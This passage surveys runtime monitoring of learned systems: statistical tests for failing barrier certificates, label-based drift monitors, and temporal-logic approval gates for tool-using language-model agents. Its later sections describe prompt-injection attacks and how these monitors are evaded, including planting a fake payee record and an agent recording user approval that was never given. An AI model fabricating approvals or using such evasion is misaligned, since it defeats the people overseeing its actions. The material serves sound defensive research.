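Predicting from recent observations still requires assumptions. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial to the machine's latest states and extend it forward. Their error bound requires limits on how sharply the path can change. For example, if a monitor assumes constant speed but the machine can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the prediction may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres after half a second and 4.8 metres after 2.2 seconds. Someone has to know the acceleration limit already, because it can't be worked out from the past path.

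Engineers can also calibrate the region against measurements. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes how to enlarge a model's predictions until they enclose the real system's recorded behaviour. If the predictions enclose everything the system can do, safety results for the model also hold for the system. Lützow and colleagues tested the approach on a car's brakes, including a hydraulic unit whose inner workings they treated as unknown. After a design change, engineers can enlarge the region at once and recalibrate it when they have new measurements.

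The resulting guarantee is statistical. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains, finite samples can show that the model encloses those samples, but not that it encloses everything the system might do. A learned agent may also give sequences of commands that nobody tried during calibration. A monitor can catch some prediction errors by checking whether each new state lies inside the region it predicted earlier, but by then it has already relied on that prediction. Larger regions reduce this risk but slow the checks and produce more warnings.

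*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes auditing the certificate statistically, using the changes in *B* that the monitor observes, when engineers have no model they can defend.

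## A statistical test for when a learned certificate stops holding

A certificate that held during training can fail after deployment, for example because a motor wears out or the load changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Zhipeng Cao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a second monitor that checks for such failures. It computes the certificate's value at each state the machine reaches and raises an alarm if the values climb more than chance would explain. Unlike a monitor that verifies the certificate over the region ahead, it needs no model of the machine's motion.

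### The condition under test

Cao and colleagues use a probabilistic barrier certificate, whose value at the starting state is an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. High values of their function *B* mean danger, the reverse of the drone's *h*. As before, *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next.

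Designers can build the first two conditions into the software. The network's last layer outputs only positive numbers, and the program sets *B* to 1 outside the safe region. The third condition depends on how the machine really moves, so it can stop holding. It serves as the null hypothesis, the assumption that a test keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough:

E[*B*(*x*ₜ₊₁) | everything observed up to time *t*] ≤ *B*(*x*ₜ).

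A single rise in *B* does not refute the certificate, because a gust of wind can raise *B* at any step even if the certificate is valid. The monitor has to test whether the rises are too large or too frequent. If it ran an ordinary significance test with a 5 per cent error rate on fresh data at every step, it would almost certainly raise a false alarm within a hundred steps. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to stop depends on earlier results. Cao and colleagues use a test that stays valid however often the results are checked.

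### Betting against the certificate

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that *B* will rise. Before each step, the gambler chooses a stake λₜ using only what has happened so far. If *B* then changes by δ, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the betting factor

*E*ₜ₊₁ = 1 + λₜδₜ₊₁.

With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.01 in *B* multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a fall of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.95. The gambler's current wealth, *M*ₜ, is the product of all the factors so far, and it measures the evidence against the certificate. The stake may not exceed 1/*B*(*x*ₜ), which keeps the wealth from going below zero because *B* can fall by at most its present value.

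If the certificate is valid, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so no strategy makes the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If that happened with a probability above 1 in 20, the gambler's average wealth would exceed 1 unit, which fair bets cannot achieve. A monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm limit therefore raises its alarm when the wealth reaches 20. (The same inequality, applied to *B* itself, gives the certificate's bound on the risk of reaching an unsafe state.)

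Suppose *B* starts at 0.02, a worn motor makes it rise by 5 per cent at every step, and the gambler always stakes the maximum. The evidence then also grows by 5 per cent a step, reaching 19.6 after 61 steps and 20.6 after 62, when the monitor raises the alarm. By then *B* is 0.41, still well below 1.

If *B* had started at 0.1, it would have passed 1 after 48 steps, when the evidence was 10.4. The machine could therefore have been in an unsafe state 14 steps before the alarm. No other strategy would have been faster, because the limit on stakes prevents a rise in *B* from multiplying the evidence by more than it multiplies *B*.

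### Choosing the stake

Cao and colleagues compare two strategies. The "direct" strategy always stakes the maximum, so the evidence equals *B* divided by *B*'s starting value. It raises an alarm when *B* reaches 20 times that value, which is much easier when *B* starts at 0.001 than at 0.1.

The adaptive strategy stakes more when *B* has recently been rising steadily, and nothing when its recent changes add up to a fall. It divides the sum of past changes by the sum of their squares, and gives each change 8 per cent less weight with every step. Without this discount, the first sum would be the total change since the start, so an early fall could hide a later rise.

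Suppose *B* falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4. The direct strategy loses 90% of its wealth during the fall and ends with 2 units. A gambler who bet nothing during the fall and staked the maximum throughout the climb would end with 20. The adaptive strategy can come close to this, but it needs a few steps to detect the climb.

The threshold can also vary during a run. In a run of 400 steps, Cao and colleagues' "patient" version starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20, so that brief disturbances at the beginning don't raise alarms. Their "impatient" version starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20. It can detect problems sooner, but the limit on false alarms rises from 5 to 13.6 per cent. They prove that if a fixed schedule sets the threshold below 20 at any step, some sequence of fair bets breaks the 5 per cent limit.

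### Alarm rates in simulation

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. Of the four certificates, two were valid, one was valid until they added a disturbance at step 100, and one, a neural network trained on samples, was invalid from the start. The table gives the results with the constant threshold of 20.

| Certificate | Highest alarm rate from any starting state, direct | Highest alarm rate from any starting state, adaptive | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5%, direct | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5%, adaptive |
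|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, system with one variable | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid, oscillator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Neural certificate, invalid from the start | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

Alarm rates for valid certificates stayed within the 5 per cent limit, as the theorem requires. With the impatient threshold, the highest rates were 11.4 per cent for direct betting and 3.5 per cent for adaptive betting, both within the limit of 13.6 per cent. When the certificate was invalid, adaptive betting produced frequent alarms from many more starting states than direct betting did. Direct betting worked best where *B* started very low.

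But an alarm rate above 5 per cent is a modest standard for detection. With the patient threshold, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in only about 47 per cent of the runs with each invalid certificate. An alarm also doesn't mean that the system will become unsafe, since none of the million runs of the disturbed oscillator did. With the neural certificate, 43 per cent of runs left the safe region, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent.

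Detection also depended on an additional cap that the adaptive strategy places on its stake. For the disturbed oscillator, the alarm rates exceeded 5 per cent only with a cap of 100 or more, and the main experiments used exactly 100. Another machine may need a different value, and its operators won't have a set of known failures to tune it on. A bad choice is easy to overlook because the false-alarm guarantee still holds. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid test of this kind can have no power to detect anything. The simplest case is a gambler who never bets, whose wealth stays at 1 and so never triggers an alarm.

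### A robot arm with six faults

The last test used a pre-trained neural network called π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, the arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Cao and colleagues trained one certificate for each task on 20 runs without faults, then injected six faults:

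- They rotated the arm's commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees.
- They rotated the commands by 90 degrees and also suppressed small movements.
- They pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons.

Each fault had 30 runs, which makes 180 in total. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
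|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 (46.1%) |
| Impatient | about 27% | 19 of 180 (10.6%) |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 (22.2%) |
| Patient | 10% | 65 of 180 (36.1%) |

The best result therefore has the weakest guarantee. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without faults, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent. It added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, a small fraction of the 50 milliseconds between commands to the arm.

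Most of the 19 remaining failures happened quickly. In some combinations of task and fault, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, which was too soon for enough evidence to accumulate. When an alarm came before the exit, the median lead was 52 steps, or about 2.6 seconds. That is enough time to lock an arm's brakes, but a machine with a slower fallback might need more.

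Stopping the arm did not help it complete more tasks; it completed 12 of 180 without the monitor and 10 with it. Cao and colleagues then used a few recorded runs to estimate how each fault distorted the commands, and corrected for the distortion. With this correction, the arm completed 101 tasks, and one run was still unsafe.

The theorem limits false alarms within a run if the certificate is valid. The fall from 83 unsafe runs to 19 is an experimental result for six faults, and no theorem establishes whether it would extend to others.

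### Many episodes, or one that never ends

Cao and colleagues' monitor resets the gambler's wealth to 1 at the start of every episode, or run of the machine. The 5 per cent limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately, so a hundred episodes with a valid certificate can produce up to five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a hundred episodes below 5 per cent, an operator can lower the limit to 0.05 per cent per episode. This raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000, and wealth that grows by 5 per cent a step then takes 156 steps to reach it instead of 62.

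Resetting also discards evidence. The neural certificate in the simulations was invalid from the start, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold. When Cao and colleagues shortened the episodes to 100 steps, the monitor raised no alarms. A robot that works in short episodes could therefore repeat the same small violation thousands of times without an alarm. Carrying evidence over between episodes could solve this, but Cao and colleagues leave that to future work.

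For machines with no natural episodes, statisticians usually limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a class of monitors with such a limit. One way to build such a monitor is to place a new one-unit bet at every step and add up the wealth from all the bets. After *t* steps the gambler has staked *t* units, so with a valid certificate the total is at most *t* on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches *b*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *b* steps, and the chance of a false alarm by step *t* is at most *t*/*b*.

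For a robot that takes 20 steps a second, a threshold of one million means at least 14 hours on average before a false alarm, and at most a 7.2 per cent chance of one in the first hour. This high threshold delays detection only slightly. A bet that grows by 5 per cent a step reaches one million in 284 steps, or about 14 seconds, and each tenfold increase in the threshold adds only 47 steps. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that, for averages of bounded measurements, the delay must grow with the logarithm of the allowed time between false alarms, and that a monitor can achieve this rate.

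The average time to a false alarm can mislead on its own, because a monitor that raises one immediately half the time and after two million steps otherwise also averages a million steps. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any given step, which Ramdas's monitors provide. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that putting a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm can make the average detection delay infinite.

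### Does a proved auditor end the regress?

Cao and colleagues' auditor is a good candidate for the trusted component at the end of a chain of monitors. At each step it evaluates the certificate once, does a little arithmetic and compares two numbers. Its false-alarm guarantee holds however the certificate was produced, so nobody has to prove it again after retraining.

Programmers can also prove that monitoring software does what its specification requires, as in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020). This is hard in general because, as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* points out, the proof has to cover every process that the monitor might observe. *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016) proves that a monitor detects every deviation from an application's specification and never raises a false alarm. This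 guarantee holds only if the user establishes the proof's assumptions.

The statistical auditor's main assumption is that the recorded states are accurate. If a sensor freezes, *B* stops changing, every betting factor equals 1, and the evidence stays constant while the arm moves towards the edge of its workspace. Drift that does not appear in any internal record has the same effect. The definition of "unsafe" also has to be right. A certificate that concerns only the edge of the workspace does not account for a person's hand inside it.

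A proof can therefore end the regress for false alarms, as long as somebody checks the sensors and the software. It doesn't do so for misses, because no theorem limits how often the auditor overlooks an invalid certificate, and none could without an assumption about how fast *B* rises. Another auditor that reads the same states would not help much. Independent evidence would help, and the most direct kind is a correct answer to compare with the learned component's output.

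### A few true labels and many guesses

Such answers, called labels, also let a monitor test whether error rates have risen for components without a barrier certificate, such as image classifiers and language models. But labels are scarce, because a component would hardly be needed if its correct answers were easy to get.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with guesses from a helper model. At each step in their main experiments, the monitor receives one input with a true label and 15 without. The helper labels all 16. The single true label is used to correct the helper's bias:

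estimated error = error on the unlabelled inputs according to the helper + (true error − error according to the helper) on the labelled inputs.

Suppose that over many steps, the error rate estimated from the helper's labels is 10 per cent on the unlabelled inputs and 9 per cent on the labelled inputs, where the true rate is 14 per cent. The corrected estimate is 10 + (14 − 9) = 15 per cent. This estimate is right on average even if the helper is poor, because the helper's bias cancels out. A good helper makes the estimate less noisy, so the monitor can reach a conclusion sooner.

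The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the error before deployment by more than a set tolerance. The chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment stays below a chosen limit, without assumptions about how the inputs change. The default limit in the experiments was 25 per cent, which is loose for a safety system.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images given to a classifier. The true average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no new labels raised no alarm in the test period. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined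 monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the monitor that used only true labels at about step 530, so the guesses shortened the delay but most of it remained. A stronger helper shortened it further, with the alarm at step 450 for GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 for the weakest helper tested.

Part of the delay comes from averaging errors over the whole deployment. Suppose a model has made errors 10 per cent of the time for 1,000 steps, its error rate then jumps to 50 per cent, and the tolerance is an increase of 5 percentage points. The average passes 15 per cent only after another 143 steps. If the model had run at the 10 per cent error rate for 10,000 steps, this would take 1,429 steps. A longer good record therefore slows detection, even before accounting for statistical uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they want to detect lasting deterioration, and they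 note that other methods test the error at each moment.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, object that an alarm doesn't determine how to respond. Their controller links the evidence of drift to a list of responses, each with a cost. Requesting a label costs 0.05 units, rolling back to an earlier model 1.5 and retraining 12. The controller can request at most 3,000 labels in total and must wait 800 steps between retrainings. It uses unlabelled signals to estimate the kind of drift, since better calibration may be enough for one kind while another requires new labels and retraining.

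Lamaakal and colleagues' safety rule lets the model continue only while there is strong evidence that its error is low enough, whereas Zhang and colleagues' monitor lets it continue until there is strong evidence that its error is too high. The controller picks recent inputs at random, obtains their labels, and computes an upper limit on the error rate in a recent window. If that limit exceeds 20 per cent, a fallback such as human review takes over. A lack of labels therefore triggers the fallback, while in Zhang and colleagues' design it results in no alarm. The theorem accordingly limits misses, in that there is a 95 per cent probability that the model never operates automatically while the error rate in the window exceeds 20 per cent.

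In practice, the average error rate over the window responds slowly to a change, because the window covers 1,024 inputs and labels arrive 50 steps late. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 50 per cent, the average passes 20 per cent only about 306 steps later, even if every input has a label.

In a test with tissue images from several hospitals, the full controller spent no steps above the error limit, compared with 7 for the same controller without the upper limit and 46 for a system that only raised alarms. But these figures don't fit the published settings. The controller requests at most 64 labels at one check, and by the paper's own formula the margin for uncertainty is then at least 30 percentage points. Even if all 64 answers were correct, the upper limit would stay above 20 per cent, so the fallback would never switch off. The first check would require about 180 labels with no errors.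 The reported costs are also puzzling, because adapting the model is listed at 1 unit per step, yet the method that adapts at every step totals 58 units on a stream long enough for several retrainings 1,200 steps apart. The design is worth pursuing, but the experiments are weak evidence for it.

### Where the labels come from

Cao and colleagues' auditor needs no labels while it runs, because the certificate scores every state. The label-based monitors need a steady supply of labels, which in most of the experiments came from benchmarks with known answers. Lamaakal and colleagues simulated delayed labels by withholding each answer for 50 steps.

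Zhang and colleagues also tested a radio receiver, which gets true labels during operation. Transmitters regularly send pilot symbols, which the receiver knows in advance, so the monitor can compare them with the learned decoder's output. A language-model agent usually has no similar source of labels. Someone has to read what it did and decide whether it complied with the specification, which takes time and can go wrong. The helper model can't replace these labels, because the accuracy of its guesses depends on having true labels to correct them.

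Lamaakal and colleagues' upper limit requires a random sample from the recent window, so it no longer applies if reviewers label only the cases that users complain about. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving a small share of the labels for random checks and using the rest where problems seem likely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses more flexible betting tests, which remain valid when an auditor chooses new cases based on earlier results.

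## Temporal-logic rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and software between the agent and its tools can record every call that passes through it. A monitor can check this record, called a trace, against rules about the order of events exactly, without estimating an error rate. For example, it can check the rule "ask before you delete" if the trace records who approved what, and when. The main difficulty is getting a trace that records this reliably.

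### From tool calls to a rule

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each tool call with the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the run. A labeller, which may be a few lines of code or another language model, then turns events into facts that a rule can refer to. For example, a call that removes draft.doc becomes destructive(draft.doc), and a user's "yes, delete the draft" becomes approved(draft.doc).

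In first-order temporal logic, the rule "an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object" is

□ ∀*o* (destructive(*o*) → ◆ approved(*o*)).

The box means "at every step", ∀*o* means "for every object *o*", the arrow means "if … then", and the black diamond means "now or at some earlier step". "First-order" means the rule can use variables for objects. Without variables, it could only require every deletion to follow some approval, so approval for one file would justify deleting another.

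A monitor checks the rule by keeping a list of approved objects and looking up the object of every destructive call. Because the rule is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by blocking destructive calls on unapproved objects before they run.

### One trace that passes and one that fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. This trace passes:

1. The agent lists the folder, which contains draft.doc and contract.pdf. The labeller outputs nothing relevant.
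2. The agent proposes deleting draft.doc and the user agrees. The labeller outputs approved(draft.doc), and the monitor adds the file to its list.
3. The agent calls the delete tool on draft.doc. The labeller outputs destructive(draft.doc). The file is on the list, so the call runs.

In the failing trace, the first two steps are the same, but the agent then calls the delete tool on contract.pdf. That file is not on the list, so the gate blocks the call.

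Under this rule an approval never expires, so if the user creates a new draft.doc a month later, the agent may delete it without asking again. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within the past 24 hours". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule in MonPoly, an established monitoring program. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and accepted a third export made 10 hours after the user consented again. Gu and Zhu's gate is stricter in another way, because each deployment uses up one approval.

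Some rules require a later action, for example that the agent eventually pays every valid invoice. If a run never ended, a monitor could never show that the agent had broken such a rule, but an agent's session does end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats the obligation as pending and counts it as violated only if the session closes without the payment. The monitor then has a definite verdict, but it comes too late to prevent the violation.

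How a monitor responds to a violation also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on twelve kinds of procedure. One gate blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. With this gate, compliance improved for five models and fell slightly for the other two, both strong models. A stricter gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four models because it gave them no chance to recover.

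### Checking a call before it runs

AGENT-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, builds the check into the generation of tool calls. One of its rules for a shop's customer-service agent says that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the user by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that user. The check works as follows:

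1. The language model proposes a call.
2. AGENT-C reads any facts that the rule needs from the shop's database, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, checks whether the trace with the new call added can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules.
4. If it can, the call runs. If not, AGENT-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of attempts it records an error instead.

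Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that AGENT-C allows. The solver also runs when the agent tries to end the session. If an obligation is still pending, AGENT-C marks the ending as an error, though it can't make the agent carry out the missing action.

The system was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

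| Model | Conformance, no guard | Conformance, AGENT-C | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Models with public weights conformed 37.8 per cent of the time without a guard. A simpler rule system, AgentSpec, raised this to 82.3 per cent, a language model acting as judge to 73.8 per cent, and AGENT-C again reached 100 per cent. In 34 further tasks, a simulated user tried to make the agent break the policy, and AGENT-C prevented every harmful call sequence the researchers had listed.

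The rise in completed tasks is the more informative result, because blocking often makes agents less useful, whereas a score of 100 per cent on the rules that AGENT-C enforces is already expected from the theorem. Kamath and colleagues wrote those rules by hand from the benchmark's policy documents, and the theorem does not guarantee that the rules are correct.

They also gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed" that records user confirmations. Because the language model decides when to call this tool, it could record a confirmation that the user never gave, and a rule that relies on the record would accept the calls that follow. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, makes the general point that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval.

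### Language models lose track of long sequences

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares two ways of checking whether an agent kept to its rules. In the first, a language model reads the whole trace and judges whether the agent complied. In the second, a language model only labels the events, and a program called TRAC does the temporal reasoning. After every step, TRAC rewrites the rule into what remains to be done. For example, "Ship the parcel, then send a receipt" becomes "send a receipt" once the parcel has left. TRAC reports a violation if no later events could satisfy the remaining rule.

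The audit used logs of agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game or carried out simple science experiments. Their instructions included rules such as delivering one package before another. Across 40 runs, TRAC with a language model as labeller found violations more accurately than language models that judged the logs directly. Even small labelling models did better with TRAC than the largest models did as judges.

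Giving the judges a correct list of facts for every step did not reliably help them, so much of their difficulty lay in the temporal reasoning. To isolate it, Alamdari and colleagues generated random events such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked whether one event occurred at some point after another. They varied three things:

- The gap between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to make more errors at a gap of about 10 and fell to nearly random answers.
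- The number of rules to check at once ranged from 1 to 20, and accuracy fell as it grew.
- The number of objects described at each step also varied, and smaller models did worse with more of them.

Frontier models handled the simple rule well in the tests that varied the gap and the number of objects, but they showed the same decline when the rule combined several temporal conditions. Newer models may do better. The experiment also gave the models no tools, and a model that can run code could run a monitor. Either way, a few lines of conventional software can check such rules without error.

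Alamdari and colleagues also built a predictive monitor. It has the agent generate several possible continuations of up to three steps and counts how many break a rule. If too many do, an intervening monitor acts in one of three ways:

- It has the agent generate five outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the unfulfilled part of the rule to the agent's instructions.
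- It replaces the agent's output with that of a copy whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The method that worked may differ between combinations, so an operator would need to test which one suits a particular agent. The forecasts also leave out any tool result that would change the agent's plan, because the later steps in each continuation are generated as if the agent receives no new input.

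### A formal monitor on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well temporal rules detect attacks in data other researchers had published. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device's settings.

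The runs came from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually until the last one does damage. R-Judge is a collection of records of safe and unsafe agent behavior.

| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
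| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, final harmful step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Kekatos and colleagues consider the false-alarm rate too high for a gate and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. Review could still be a lot of work, because if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the AgentDojo rates would produce about 41 false alarms for every real detection.

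Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 chains in STAC, so the software was not the problem. But the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the exception "unless someone approved it" never applied, and the rules fired on every risky kind of action, as a list of forbidden words would. In the banking tasks they detected 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2 per cent of ordinary runs, because a banking agent's job is to make payments.

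More specific rules raised fewer false alarms but also detected fewer attacks. For example, a banking agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In a legitimate run, it pays a supplier whose account number came from the transaction lookup, while in an attack it pays an account number that appears only in an email. The final calls look alike, but a rule can distinguish them by using earlier steps in the run and allowing payments only to payees who already appear in the account data. Compared with the general payment rule, this rule reduced false alarms on ordinary banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, while detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. There were only 25 ordinary banking runs, but pooling 700 from many models confirmed the reduction in false alarms.

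An attacker can exploit the same rule. Kekatos and colleagues took 403 banking runs that the monitor had flagged and added one line to each, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94 per cent of them. A similar addition for email recipients worked in 99 per cent of 203 runs.

The fix was to trust an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped all of these attacks without changing detection or false alarms. It would not stop an attacker who controls the lookup tool. On runs without planted lines, the weak and strong rules gave identical results, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness.

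On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7 per cent. A gate could have intervened in both groups. These results come from replayed runs, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a refusal.

### Wrong rules, wrong labels and unrecorded events

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly and still give the wrong verdict on what the agent did. Three errors can cause this, and each needs a different check.

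| Error | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The company wants approval from the past day, but the rule accepts approval from any time. | Try the rule on example traces. |
| Wrong label | The user writes "fine, once Maria has read it", and the labeller outputs approved(draft.doc). | Compare a sample of labels with people's judgements. |
| Unrecorded event | The agent runs a script that deletes the file, and the trace shows only that a script ran. | Compare the trace with the storage system's own log. |

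Labelling is the least reliable part of a learned monitor. A program can read from the call whether a payment exceeds $10,000, but it usually takes judgement to decide whether a message counts as approval or a paragraph contains personal data, and often a language model has to make that judgement. TRAC's theorem assumes that the labeller never makes a mistake. With a learned labeller, the proof still covers the reasoning from labels to verdict, but a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict.

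If the labeller misses a real approval, the gate blocks a permitted action and someone has to approve it again. If it finds an approval that nobody gave, the agent may delete the file, and under the rule above the false approval never expires. If a labeller wrongly finds approval to delete a certain file in 1 per cent of the messages that mention it, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false approval after 20 such messages is 18 per cent.

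Even simple labellers make mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues labelled tools by matching word patterns in their names. At first, the pattern "ack" also matched unrelated tools for Slack, a workplace chat program, so the monitor counted them as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent. They then labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the corrected patterns fully matched the hand labels for 47 of them. With the rules unchanged, false alarms on AgentDojo ranged from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent across four sets of labels.

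Xiao and colleagues avoid learned labels by allowing only fixed tests, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how often the agent has called a tool. The same trace always gets the same verdict, which makes errors easier to reproduce and correct. But a fixed test can still be consistently wrong. For example, a pattern that looks for "yes" as a sign of approval also matches "yes, I saw your message."

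A safer source of approval is a separate system that the agent can't write to. If the user presses a button next to the words "Delete draft.doc", the system can record the approval with the user's name, the file and the time, so nobody has to interpret a sentence to decide whether the user approved. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve items for every event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and how trustworthy the source is.

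Recording more fields would not be enough for AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, where the user and the agent converse, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain clear permission before the agent changes anything. A similar search of STAC found clear permission before the harmful step in 0.6 per cent of chains.

The limit on supervisors that miss some events also applies here. Ferrando shows that if two histories produce the same observations but require different verdicts, no monitor can judge both correctly. A cautious gate can refuse in both cases, but it will then block some permitted actions. Removing events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. For example, if a rule requires approval within the last six events, filtering out routine diagnostics may make an old approval count as recent.

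Like Gu and Zhu, Ferrando requires that no action bypass the gate. The action must also not happen if the monitor refuses it or fails, and the gate must check each action against what has actually happened so far. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and sends two payments of $60 at the same moment. If the gate checks both before either has gone through, each appears to be within the limit. The gate therefore has to check and release such payments one at a time.

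A monitor also has to distinguish attempted actions from those that took effect. If an agent asks to delete a file without approval and the gate refuses, the audit log should record the attempt, but the file still exists. A monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation would also block the same deletion after the user has approved it. Whether an agent should be allowed to keep trying after a refusal is a separate question.

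### Rules that a language model translates

Few companies write their policies in temporal logic, so it is tempting to have a language model translate them. A translation can be a valid formula with the wrong meaning. For "get approval before deleting a file", a model might write

□ ∀*o* (destructive(*o*) → ◇ approved(*o*)),

where the white diamond means "now or at some later step". This formula allows the agent to delete the file and ask afterwards. A syntax checker would accept it, and the monitor would enforce it faithfully.

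Dantas and colleagues describe the same pattern of translations that are well formed but wrong in meaning, though their low figures for translation accuracy come from a single benchmark. They rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main findings as very low. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that frontier models can translate policies into AGENT-C's language, which has a small vocabulary of terms such as "before" and "after", but they wrote the rules for their main experiments themselves.

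Someone therefore has to check each translation against the policy. A manager who can't read the formula can still judge example traces, and a trace where the approval comes after the deletion would reveal the mistake above. Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing rules directly in terms of the available tools and their arguments. This removes one source of error but requires an author who understands both the policy and the notation.

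### Obligations that need more than temporal logic

Some obligations depend on where data could travel. Suppose a hospital must not let patient records reach an outside company, and an agent connects the records server to a shared server that is already connected to the company. No records have moved yet, but they can now reach the company in two steps. To detect this, a monitor must follow chains of connections of any length through a network that changes while the agent works. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) argue that first-order temporal logic can't in general express this, and use a separate monitor that searches a map of the network.

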